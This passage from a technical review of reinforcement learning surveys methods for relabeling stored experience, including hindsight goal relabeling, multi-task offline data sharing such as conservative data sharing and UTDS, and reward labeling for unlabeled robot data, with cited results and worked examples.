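All-goals updating avoids having to choose substitute goals, and it should also avoid the bias toward lucky outcomes. In the shortcut example, each of the 100 attempts would count once toward G and once toward the ditch, so the estimate for G would be 25/100.

Matthews and colleagues tested their fast version of this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. The game's worlds differ in every episode, so a goal cannot be a particular state. They instead defined goals such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe, and many of these can be true at the same time. Their method had a higher average success rate than networks that take a single goal as input when there were 512 goals, but not when there were 136 goals in a simpler version of the game.

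The all-goals network did well on hard goals but sometimes worse on easy ones. The researchers attribute this to the network having to produce values for every goal when the agent needs them for only one. They trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values. If the agent has only ever reached a hard goal by accident, the ordinary network's values for it are near zero, so the all-goals network determines the choice. Once the agent starts reaching that goal on purpose, the ordinary network learns more accurate values and mostly determines the choice instead. The combination performed well on both sets of goals.

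### Relabeling hidden tasks, instructions and objective weights

In meta-learning, an agent learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, and it must work out the current task from its recent experience. Relabeling cannot give each transition its own substitute goal, because the agent needs a batch of experience from one task to identify that task. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) relabels each batch with a single substitute task. Its agents, trained only with rewards for success, performed about as well as agents trained with rewards for getting closer to the goal.

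Goals can also be written instructions. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted each episode into text and asked a language model what instruction the agent seemed to be following. The agent then trained on the episode with the model's answers as instructions. To compute the rewards, the program converted each step and each instruction into a list of numbers and measured how similar the two lists were. An instruction counted as completed once the similarity passed a threshold.

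These labels are no longer exact. The language model can describe an episode wrongly, which is partly why the researchers added instructions written by fixed rules. The similarity score can also be high for a step that only resembles the instruction. For example, walking up to a tree might score highly for "collect wood" even if the agent collects none. The method still beat the baselines on nearly every instruction in the simpler version of Craftax, averaged over three runs. This suggests that imperfect labels can be useful when correct ones are scarce, although the comparison does not isolate how much the errors reduced performance.

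Some agents have several objectives and take as input a set of weights that says how much each one matters. Hindsight preference replay relabels stored experience with new weights, and the resulting labels are exact. Suppose a step earns 2 for speed and −1 for energy use. Its reward is 1.7 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 with equal weights of 0.5. A program can recompute the reward for any weights if the buffer stores the two scores separately, but not if it stores only the total of 1.7. Drawing the new weights at random, regardless of how the episode turned out, also avoids the bias toward lucky outcomes.

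## Sharing relabeled data across tasks

Hindsight replay usually changes only the goal in the reward function. Relabeling also works between tasks with entirely different reward functions, as long as the dynamics are the same. For example, a robot arm's attempts to lift carrots can become training data for lifting bottles. Similarly, when an agent's reward function changes, its old buffer holds data from one task and the new reward function defines another. But when the agent learns offline, adding another task's data can worsen its performance, even if every new label is exact.

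### The effective dataset

Suppose there are several tasks with the same states, actions and dynamics. Task i has its own reward function and its own stored data, D(i). To share task j's data with task i, a program relabels them with task i's reward function. Call the result D(j→i). The effective dataset for task i is its own data plus everything relabeled for it:

D_eff(i) = D(i) ∪ D(j→i) for every other task j

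Sharing changes the effective behaviour policy as well as the amount of data. This policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the records for that state. Suppose a state appears 10 times in a jumping task's data, where the robot always jumps, and 90 times in a running task's data, where it always steps forward. For the jumping task, the behaviour policy's probability of jumping in this state falls from 1 to 0.1 after sharing.

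### Three tasks for a walking robot

*Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar et al., 2021) measured the effect of sharing relabeled data across three tasks for walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot: running forward, running backward and jumping. The running tasks reward speed in the right direction, and the jumping task rewards height and penalises horizontal speed.

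The researchers used three kinds of data. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "expert" data come from a fully trained one, and "medium-replay" data are the replay buffer from the early part of training. They trained a policy for each task with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic offline algorithm that lowers the critic's values for a wide range of actions and raises them for the actions in the data. They compared training on each task's own data with training on the whole effective dataset. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy trained only on the task's own data and the effective behaviour policy.

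| Task and data | Transitions | Return without sharing | Return sharing all | KL without sharing | KL sharing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, medium-replay | 109,900 | 999 | 966 | 3.70 | 10.39 |
| Backward, medium-replay | 109,980 | 1,299 | 1,148 | 4.55 | 12.70 |
| Jump, medium-replay | 109,511 | 1,603 | 1,225 | 3.57 | 15.89 |
| Forward, medium | 27,646 | 297 | 849 | 6.53 | 11.78 |
| Backward, medium | 31,298 | 208 | 600 | 4.44 | 10.13 |
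| Jump, medium | 100,000 | 351 | 776 | 5.57 | 21.27 |
| Forward, medium-replay | 109,900 | 590 | 701 | 1.49 | 7.76 |
| Backward, medium | 31,298 | 615 | 757 | 1.91 | 12.20 |
| Jump, expert | 5,000 | 1,575 | 885 | 3.12 | 27.50 |

Each group of three rows is a separate experiment. When all three tasks had medium data, sharing raised the average return from 285 to 748. When all three had medium-replay data, it lowered the average from 1,300 to 1,113.

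The largest loss was in the third experiment, where the jumping task had only 5,000 transitions, all from an expert. Sharing added 141,198 transitions of running, so the expert's jumps made up 3.4% of the effective dataset. The return for jumping fell from 1,575 to 885, although the expert data remained in the dataset and all the labels were correct.

The divergence rose in all nine cases, including the five in which sharing helped. With medium data, the divergence for jumping almost quadrupled while the return more than doubled. A large divergence therefore does not necessarily mean that sharing will hurt. The quality of a task's own data also seems to matter, because staying close to a mediocre policy has little benefit.

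### The safe policy improvement bound

Yu and colleagues explain these results with a bound from earlier work on pessimistic algorithms. With high probability, the return J of the learned policy π satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(β) − c/(1 − γ)² · E[ √( D(π, β) / n(s) ) ] + α/(1 − γ) · D(π, β)

Here β is the behaviour policy, D(π, β) measures how much π differs from β, n(s) is the number of records of state s, and E is an average over the states and actions that π would visit. The constant α sets how strongly the algorithm keeps π close to the data, and c is another constant.

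The bound starts from J(β), the return of the behaviour policy β that produced the data. Adding poor data lowers J(β). For example, adding the running data to the jumping data changes β from an expert jumper to a policy that mostly runs.

Sampling error arises because the algorithm improves the policy for an environment estimated from the data, and that estimate is less accurate in states with few records. Quadrupling the records in a state halves the error if the divergence D(π, β) stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the divergence also quadruples. Sharing therefore reduces the error in a state only if it increases the number of records there by a larger factor than it increases the divergence.

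In the expert jumping example, the KL divergence grew 8.8-fold while the dataset grew 29-fold. The error probably rose, because the new records came from a running robot, which spends little time in the states that a jumping robot visits. If the records had been spread evenly over those states, the error would have fallen. This calculation is rough because the bound uses a different measure of divergence.

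The algorithm maximises the policy's return minus a penalty proportional to D(π, β), so the policy departs from the data only if the estimated gain in return is at least as large as the penalty. This guarantees a gain over β in the environment as estimated from the data, and the last term of the bound adds it back.

After sharing, a policy that keeps jumping incurs a large penalty, and one that avoids the penalty has to act more like a runner. Either policy can perform worse than one trained only on the expert's 5,000 transitions. Yu and colleagues expect the same problem with any offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the data.

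### Conservative data sharing

Yu and colleagues first considered sharing a transition only if it brought the behaviour policy closer to the learned policy. This rule was too cautious because it rejected data that would have helped despite increasing the divergence between the two policies, as in the experiment with medium data.

Their main method, conservative data sharing, treats the choice of data as part of the optimisation. Ideally, it would choose the policy and the effective behaviour policy together to maximise the return minus the divergence penalty. This is intractable, so the method approximates it by preferring transitions with high conservative Q-values, meaning Q-values that already include the penalty for straying from the data. In its hard form, the rule adds a relabeled transition (s, a, rᵢ, s′) to task i's data if

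Δ = Q̂(s, a, i) − P ≥ 0

Q̂ is the conservative Q-value for task i, and P is the top k% quantile of the conservative Q-values in task i's own data. Suppose k is 10 and the best tenth of the jumping task's own records have values of 40 or more. The rule adds a running record with a value of 45 for jumping and leaves out one with a value of 35. Depending on the values, the rule can add all of the other tasks' data or none of it.

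The soft form, which the researchers used in practice, gives each relabeled transition a weight in the training loss:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

The temperature τ is a running average of Δ, kept within a range the researchers set by hand. At τ = 5, the records with values of 45 and 35 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and one with a value of 25 would have a weight of 0.05. In experiments without images, half of each batch came from the task's own data and half from relabeled data.

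The weights roughly matched how related the tasks were. For a simulated robot arm learning to open a door, transitions from closing the door had an average weight of 0.46, those from opening a drawer 0.10, and those from closing a drawer 0.02. The pattern was weaker when the target was closing the drawer: transitions from opening the drawer had a weight of 0.35, and those from the two door tasks had weights of 0.26 and 0.22.

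### How well conservative sharing worked

The researchers tested the method on four kinds of simulated problem:

- **Walker2d** used the mixture of data from the third experiment above.
- **Meta-World** had a robot arm opening and closing a door and a drawer, with a reward only for success. Two of the tasks had 152,000 transitions each and the other two had 2,000 expert transitions each.
- **AntMaze** had a four-legged robot reaching one of several goals in a maze. "Directed" data belonged to the goal closest to where each episode ended, while "undirected" data were assigned to goals at random.
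- **Picking and placing** had a robot arm with a camera and ten tasks, such as lifting a banana or putting an object in a bowl.

One comparison method assigns each transition to the task where its Q-value is highest. It adapts a method described in the next subsection.

| Problem | No sharing | Sharing all | Highest-value task | Conservative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (average return) | 927 | 781 | 975 | 1,014 |
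| Meta-World | 33% | 59% | 33% | 70% |
| AntMaze, medium, undirected | 22% | 23% | 9% | 37% |
| AntMaze, medium, directed | 17% | 12% | 8% | 19% |
| AntMaze, large, undirected | 13% | 17% | 1% | 23% |
| AntMaze, large, directed | 19% | 21% | 12% | 25% |
| Picking and placing | 61% | 66% | 71% | 75% |

Conservative sharing had the best average in every row, but some of its leads are small. On picking and placing, where the researchers ran each method three times, its lead over the next best method is smaller than the uncertainty of about 7 points.

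The averages also hide differences between tasks. On walker2d, conservative sharing had a return of 1,418 for jumping, much better than sharing everything (885) but no better than using the expert data alone (1,575). Its gain over not sharing came from running forward, where the return rose from 590 to 1,058. For running backward, its return was 565, compared with 757 for sharing everything, apparently because the rule rejected data that would have helped.

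Yu and colleagues state that their method cannot handle tasks with different dynamics and that it needs each task's reward as a function that a program can compute for any transition. A follow-up paper, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), calls the reward requirement a strong assumption, because in many real settings a person has to judge the outcome. It studies giving the shared data a reward of zero instead.

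The follow-up also compared the methods with correct labels on a simulated hopping robot. Each experiment added about a million transitions to 10,000 of the robot's own. Sharing everything beat not sharing in six of the seven combinations of own and added data, sometimes by a lot. Adding expert data to medium data raised the score from 29 to 108. In the seventh combination, adding medium data to expert data lowered the score from 77 to 65, while conservative sharing scored 83. Conservative sharing beat not sharing in all seven combinations and sharing everything in five.

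### Finding the task that a trajectory suits

Conservative sharing starts from a task and looks for useful data. Other methods start from a trajectory and ask which task it would be good for. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that the best way to assign tasks to stored trajectories, under an objective that rewards both return and variety of behaviour, is to draw task i for trajectory T with probability

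q(i | T) ∝ p(i) · exp( Rᵢ(T) − log Zᵢ )

Here p(i) is how common task i is, and Rᵢ(T) is the trajectory's total reward on it. The normalising term log Zᵢ is the highest value of the objective that any policy could reach on the task. Subtracting it means that a trajectory has to do well relative to what is achievable on that task.

Suppose task A gives large rewards and task B small ones. Trajectory 1 would earn 10 on A and 1 on B, while trajectory 2 would earn 8 on A and 3 on B. Assigning each trajectory to the task where it earns the most would put both in A, leaving no data for B. Estimating Z from the two trajectories gives log Z values of 9.43 for A and 2.43 for B.

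| | Reward on A | Reward on B | Reward on A minus log Z | Reward on B minus log Z | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0.88 |
| Trajectory 2 | 8 | 3 | −1.43 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Trajectory 2 now mostly becomes data for task B, where it did better than trajectory 1. Eysenbach and colleagues tested how much this term matters by adding a constant to one task's reward. Without normalisation, the program assigned too many trajectories to that task and the resulting policy performed badly.

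Hindsight replay with the final state as the goal is a special case of this formula. If the reward is 0 for ending an episode at the goal and minus infinity for ending it anywhere else, the only goal with a nonzero probability is the state where the episode ended.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, relabeling with the formula learned at least as fast as hindsight replay on six goal-reaching problems. When they made rewards much rarer in two of these, it was the only method that made progress. It also worked for tasks that hindsight replay cannot relabel, such as controlling a walking robot with different weights on height, speed and effort. Assigning tasks at random was competitive on the goal-reaching problems, as long as the researchers tuned the number of training updates.

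In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) proposed a simpler way to make tasks comparable. Their method draws a set of candidate tasks, ranks the new trajectory against recent ones on each task, and relabels it with the task on which it has the highest percentile. A faster version takes the trajectory's return on each task, subtracts the return the critic predicted at the starting state, and picks the task with the largest difference.

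To test how well the methods choose tasks, Li and colleagues ran a trained policy on 1,000 random tasks and tried to recover each task from the behaviour. The percentile method came fairly close to the correct weight on saving energy. The faster version was slightly more precise except when that weight was large, and choosing the task with the highest raw reward did poorly. On five simulated control problems, both of their methods learned faster and ended with higher returns than relabeling with random tasks.

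Some of these methods can make lucky outcomes look reliable, as hindsight replay does. Li and colleagues choose a task based on the outcome of the whole trajectory, so a lucky trajectory is more likely to become data for the task it happened to suit. When Eysenbach and colleagues relabel single transitions, they replace the total reward with the critic's value for s and a. Their choice of task then does not depend on s′, so the stored next states are still a fair sample of what the action does. Conservative sharing also chooses by s and a, so it avoids this bias.

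These methods were designed for agents that keep collecting experience. In Yu and colleagues' offline comparison, the version adapted from Eysenbach and colleagues did well on walker2d and picking and placing, but poorly on Meta-World and AntMaze. This result may not reflect how well the original method works, because Yu and colleagues describe it as choosing the highest Q-value and do not mention the normalising term.

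### Hand-made rules on real robots

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) shared data between 12 tasks on seven physical robot arms. Eight tasks involved lifting objects and four involved placing them. A network called a success detector gave each episode a reward of 1 or 0 for each task, based on the episode's last image. People labeled about 5,000 images per task to train the detector, and labeled more when the robots reached situations where it was inaccurate.

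The researchers compared using each episode for only its original task, for all 12 tasks, or for the tasks in the same hand-made group, which they called a skill. They also tested rebalancing, which gives each task an equal share of every training batch and keeps a fixed ratio of successes to failures.

| Sharing rule | Average success | Average success with rebalancing | Six tasks with least data, with rebalancing |
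|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 32% | 55% | 42% |
| Share with all tasks | 21% | 35% | 21% |
| Share within a skill | 46% | 58% | 50% |

Sharing data with all tasks was the worst rule. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which many unrelated failures obscure the ones that are informative about a task. Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement. With rebalancing, sharing within a skill raised the average by only 3 points overall, but by 8 points for the six tasks with the least data.

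However, failures from related tasks seem valuable. The robots had 5,400 episodes of trying to lift a toy sausage, 800 of them successful. The easier task of lifting any object had produced another 11,200 episodes in which the robot happened to lift the sausage, and 740,000 in which it did not. A policy trained on the sausage episodes plus only the extra successes succeeded 3% of the time. MT-Opt, which also used the failures, succeeded 39% of the time.

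Adding only successes raised their share of the data from 15% to 72%, so the first policy may have learned that almost any action succeeds. This would be the same bias as in the shortcut example, where adding successes made a risky action look reliable. But the MT-Opt policy also trained on 11 other tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

The robots had never lifted a cloth or covered an object with one by accident, so relabeling the stored data could not supply successes for these tasks. The researchers used the existing policies to collect about 14,000 attempts at the two tasks, which took the seven robots less than a day. After further training on the old and new data, the policy succeeded 70% of the time at lifting the cloth and 44% at covering an object. A policy trained without the old data reached 33% and 5%.

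Yu and colleagues tested the skill rule in their simulated version of picking and placing. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 66% for sharing everything and 75% for conservative sharing. The skill rule was the best hand-made rule on the real robots but did worse than sharing everything in simulation, which suggests that the success of such rules depends heavily on the mixture of data.

### Sharing everything with a penalty for uncertainty

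Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem comes from holding the policy close to the behaviour policy, and that without this constraint the data need no filtering. They also criticise conservative sharing for discarding potentially useful transitions and being unstable, because the selected data change whenever the critic does.

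Their method, uncertainty-based data sharing (UTDS), relabels and keeps everything. It trains several critics from different random starting points, and treats the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty, U. The critics tend to agree about actions with many records and disagree about actions with few. The training target subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the value of the next action:

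y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − b · U(s′, a′) ]

A second penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy would take but that may be missing from the data. It starts large and shrinks during training.

In the earlier state with 10 jumps and 90 steps forward, a method that kept a simple table of values would have an uncertainty about each action roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears. For jumping, 1/√n is 0.32 both before and after sharing, because the 90 new records are all steps forward. Sharing would affect a method that penalises distance from the behaviour policy, because that policy's probability of jumping falls from 1 to 0.1.

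Bai and colleagues proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one is at most the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. More data can lower this uncertainty but not raise it, so irrelevant data do not weaken the guarantee. However, the proof assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features and that the targets for actions outside the data are correct. The practical algorithm has to approximate those targets.

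In experiments with a simulated arm that had to reach four corners, sharing all data under CQL performed poorly, while UTDS outperformed single-task training in every setting. On walking tasks, UTDS generally beat conservative sharing when the task's own data were random or mediocre. Sharing added little when the task's own data already covered good behaviour well.

The comparison between UTDS and conservative sharing has two weaknesses. The methods use different offline algorithms as well as different sharing rules, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rule. Bai and colleagues also had to write their own version of conservative sharing because the original code was unavailable. Their version kept the best 10% of the other tasks' data, whereas the original rule compares those data with the target task's data and has no fixed limit on how much to keep.

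More recent work has not settled which rule is best. *CDCP* (2026), which presents a method for learning several tasks offline under safety constraints, still describes errors on actions outside the data as a significant challenge. It adds that these errors are more pronounced with several tasks because there are several sets of Q-values to estimate.

Tasks can share learned features as well as transitions. According to the theoretical analysis in *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025), when tasks depend on the same underlying features, those features can be learned from the tasks' combined data, and a new task can then reuse them and need less data of its own. The analysis still depends on how well the stored data cover the states that matter.

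Other recent papers relax the requirements for a computable reward and suitable data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses the case in which labels are hard to obtain. Its method chooses which stored transitions to label and trains a reward model to label the rest. The method favours transitions for which the reward model is uncertain and that can lead to high-value states.

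*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) addresses coverage before any relabeling. The agent first explores without a reward to learn a policy for collecting data, then uses that policy's data to estimate the reward functions of all the tasks. Guo and Moothedath assume that these functions are combinations of a few common components. This approach could prepare a dataset for several reward functions, but it requires new interaction with the environment, so it cannot fill gaps in an existing log.

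## Stored data that carry no reward labels

For many robot tasks, a program cannot compute the correct reward for a stored step, because a person has to watch a recording and judge whether the robot did the job. A log can contain hundreds of hours of recordings, so developers may have labels for only a few records.

Researchers can train a reward model on the labeled records and use its predictions for the unlabeled ones, or they can assign the unlabeled records a reward of zero. They can also adjust each prediction for uncertainty. To estimate the uncertainty, they can train several reward models and measure how much the predictions differ. For example, the predictions might average 0.6 with a spread of 0.1 for a step that resembles the labeled records, and 0.7 with a spread of 0.5 for an unfamiliar step.

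| Label | Familiar step | Unfamiliar step |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction minus the spread | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prediction plus the spread | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Subtracting the spread favours the familiar step, and adding it favours the unfamiliar one. The right choice depends mainly on whether the agent can try the unfamiliar step and observe its real reward.

### Reward sketching

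In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind relabeled a robot arm's entire history for each new task. They kept every recording regardless of its original purpose, including demonstrations by people steering the arm, attempts by trained policies, and the output of a script that moved the gripper to random places.

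For each new task, annotators watched a sample of recordings and drew a curve under each video showing how close the robot was to finishing, from 0 to 1. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute. Annotators agreed about which moments in a recording were better but used the scale differently, so the researchers trained the reward model on the order of frames within a recording. If one frame's sketched value was more than 0.2 above another's, the model's prediction for that frame had to be at least 0.1 higher. A second rule required predictions of at least 0.9 for completed frames and at most 0.7 for all others. Each step therefore has its own label on a roughly fixed scale, which comparisons between clips do not provide.

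Annotators sketched rewards for 894 recordings of lifting a green block and 1,201 of stacking it on a red one, about 2% and 3% of the 37,900 recordings in the dataset. The reward model labeled the rest. Offline policy training on the labeled data drew a quarter of each batch from recordings of the target task and the rest from the full dataset.

| Training data | Lifting, familiar objects | Lifting, new objects | Stacking, familiar objects | Stacking, new objects |
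|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| All except the random script | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Only recordings of the task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every row used the same reward models, so the differences come from the relabeled data. Each figure is based on only ten starting positions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the policies trained only on task recordings clearly failed.

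Early reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviour, and the policies learned to produce it. Annotators sketched rewards for recordings of that behaviour, and the team retrained the model and the policy, usually two or three times per task. It found these errors by running the policies on the robot, which a strictly offline project could not do. Sketching also does not suit tasks like walking, which repeat a cycle and have no steady progress to draw.

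More recent work tries to replace the annotators with general-purpose models. In *RoboReward*, Lee (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, as reward labelers for recordings of real robots. No model did well on every kind of task. Lee then trained an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on short tasks. It also improved learning on a real robot, though human-provided rewards still worked better.

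### Labeling everything zero

Yu and colleagues tested a much cheaper approach in their work on unlabeled data. They gave every unlabeled record the lowest reward possible in the task, which they set to zero by shifting the scale. Their theorem adds a term for wrong labels to the safe policy improvement bound from the previous section:

J(π) ≥ J(β) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

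As before, J(π) is the return of the learned policy, and J(β) is the return of the behaviour policy for the combined data. The new term is

reward bias = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ [ d_β(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a)

where d_β and d_π are how often an action in a state occurs in the data and under the learned policy, and f is the share of its records that have true labels. If an action has a true reward of 1, and 10 of its 100 records say so while 90 say 0, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.1. The shortfall is (1 − f)r = 0.9. The bias is large if this shortfall leads the policy to avoid good actions that are common in the data.

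Yu and colleagues give three conditions under which the extra data should outweigh the bias:

- **The labeled records are a random sample of all the records.** Then f is the same everywhere, and every reward shrinks by the same factor. If f is 0.1, policies with returns of 10 and 6 appear to have returns of 1 and 0.6, so their order does not change.
- **The two sets of data differ in quality.** If the labeled data come from an expert and the unlabeled data are poor, a reward of zero is not far wrong. If the unlabeled data are good and plentiful, they raise J(β), and a pessimistic algorithm stays close to them despite their labels.
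- **The task is long and there is a lot of unlabeled data.** Sampling error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², but reward bias grows only with 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

The hopping-robot experiments from the previous section tested this using conservative Q-learning, 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones. An expert scores about 100.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros | Zeros with reweighting | True rewards |
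|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Expert | Medium | 77 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
| Expert | Expert | 77 | 108 | 106 | 112 |
| Medium | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
| Medium | Expert | 29 | 107 | 109 | 108 |
| Random | Medium | 10 | 47 | 64 | 70 |
| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 | 103 |

In the last row, the robot hopped almost as well as the expert even though every expert transition had a reward of zero. About 99% of the data came from the expert, so staying close to the data was enough. With only 10,000 expert transitions, the score was 10 with zero rewards and 72 with true rewards. Using zero rewards also failed when the labeled data were of medium quality and the unlabeled data were random, because the new data contained little good behaviour and the labeled data already had decent coverage.

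Reweighting reduces the bias. In theory, the bias is smallest when each action's frequency in the data is proportional to √(d_L · d_π), where d_L is its frequency in the labeled data and d_π is its frequency under the learned policy. This favours actions that are common in both. These frequencies are hard to estimate, so the experiments used the Q-value-based weights from conservative data sharing. The reweighted version beat training on labeled data alone in all seven combinations, and beat zero rewards without reweighting in six.

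Labeling shared data with zero reward also worked in some cases where most of the labels were wrong. In the simulated door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the data shared from other tasks showed success at the target task, often because the door or drawer was closed from the start. The average success rate was 56% with zeros, 59% with true rewards and 33% without sharing. When the researchers filtered the shared data so that only 5% of it showed success, zeros were nearly always correct, but the average fell to 21%. The useful behaviour in the data apparently mattered more than the accuracy of the labels. But for closing the door, where 99% of the shared data showed success, the success rate was 12% with zeros and 48% with true rewards.

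Labeling this data with zero reward often worked better than using a learned reward model in these experiments. A learned model can overestimate the reward for unfamiliar steps, and training then steers the policy toward them, whereas a zero-reward label can only be too low. The advantage of zero-reward labels shrank as the amount of labeled data grew. With expert labeled data and medium-quality unlabeled data, doubling the labeled transitions to 20,000 raised the reward model's score from 52 to 97, close to the 99 achieved with zero-reward labels.

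### Subtracting a penalty from the prediction

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a middle course between trusting the reward model and ignoring it. They train ten reward models on the labeled data and label each remaining record with

r̂(s, a) = max{ μ(s, a) − kσ(s, a), 0 }

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread, and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 0, the label is the plain prediction. As k grows, every label for which the models disagree falls to zero, so zero labeling is the extreme case of this method.

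In practice, the researchers replace μ with the lowest of the ten predictions and set k automatically. The penalty grows when the unlabeled data have lower predicted rewards than the labeled data. If the average reward is 0.8 in the labeled data and 0.6 in the unlabeled data, k is 25 × 0.2/0.8, or 6.25. If the unlabeled data have the higher average, k is 0.

Their analysis also shows what unlabeled data can and cannot do. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most

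c₁/(1 − γ)² · 1/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + c₂/(1 − γ) · 1/√(N₀C₀)

Here N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled records, C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behaviour, and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the amount of data. Adding 990,000 unlabeled records to 10,000 labeled ones with the same coverage cuts the first term to a tenth. The second term does not change, because unlabeled records give information about the dynamics but not the reward. The bound assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) proves a bound with a similar split for a broader class of functions.

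The researchers tested the method with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that learns values only from actions in the data. The table shows the results with 50,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled transitions of very different quality.

| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Zeros | Prediction | Prediction with penalty | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4 | 85 | 92 | 40 |
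| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53 | 28 | 43 | 18 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0 | 95 | 101 | 16 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 26 | 3 | 40 | 23 |

Zero rewards worked badly when the unlabeled data came from an expert, whereas Yu and colleagues had found that they worked well. The two studies used different algorithms, but the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues had a hundred times as much unlabeled data as labeled data, compared with twice as much here, and their score was only 10 when the two sets were equal in size.

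Training on the penalised labels gave higher scores than training on the true rewards in every row, and so did training on the plain predictions when the unlabeled data came from an expert. The scores therefore depend on how the offline algorithm responds to different patterns of reward as well as on how accurate the labels were.

### Adding a bonus so that the agent checks

Pessimism, which penalises uncertain value estimates, suits fixed data because an offline agent cannot test those estimates. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that this is essentially the best an offline method can do in the worst case when rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. An agent that still collects experience can visit the uncertain states and record their real rewards. Raising the estimated values of those states encourages the agent to visit them, and *PAC Guarantees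 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the standard strategy in online learning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, applied this idea to old data without rewards. At each step, their program:

1. Lets the agent act, and stores the transition with its real reward.
2. Updates a reward model and a measure of novelty on that transition.
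3. Relabels the old data with the predicted reward plus a novelty bonus.
4. Trains the agent on both the new and the old data.

To measure novelty, the program uses two networks with random starting weights. It freezes one and trains the other to match the frozen network's output on every step the agent takes. The bonus is the mismatch between their outputs, which stays large for steps unlike any the agent has taken.

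Suppose the office agent has an old log of trips to the window, the kitchen and the storeroom, and only the storeroom now has a reward. At first, all three have high labels because the agent has visited none of them. It follows the log to the window and gets no reward, so the window's label falls toward zero. The same happens in the kitchen. In the storeroom it gets a reward of 1, so the label stays high and the agent keeps going back. With a penalty instead of a bonus, all three labels would start near zero, and the agent would have no reason to visit any of them.

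An ordinary novelty bonus applies to the agent's own experience, so it draws the agent back to the edge of what it has already explored. A bonus on old data can also draw it to places it has never reached. In simulated mazes, the agent explored much more with this bonus than with predicted rewards alone. In the mazes and in robot-hand tasks, the method nearly matched an agent that had the true rewards for the old data. It fell further short on robot-arm tasks with camera images.

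When the researchers removed all the old data near the goal, the agent never reached it, because nothing encouraged it to explore beyond the data that remained. Adding a novelty bonus to the new data as well fixed this. The labels also change quickly early in training, which can make learning unstable, and the method has no safeguard against that. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) uses the same kind of optimistic labels but also learns reusable skills from the old data.

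### Choosing which records to label

When developers can label only a few records, the choice of records matters. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Which Rewards Matter?* by giving true rewards to a limited number of states in a fixed dataset and zeros to the rest. There are about 1.7 million ways to choose five of 48 states. Repeatedly adding the state that improves the policy most requires at most 240 trial policies, and the result was often nearly as good as the best choice. The most useful labels kept the agent on the best path or helped it return after a mistake.

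Trial policies are expensive to evaluate, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* avoids them by using the labels to train a reward model. The analysis splits the gap to the best policy into a part due to the stored transitions, which no label can change, and a part due to uncertainty about the reward in states the best policy would visit. Labels should therefore reduce uncertainty in those states. Since the best policy is unknown, the method relies on the current one. After each new label, it refits Hu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, retrains the policy, and gives each unlabeled transition the score

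score = ρ · σ² / (1 + σ²)

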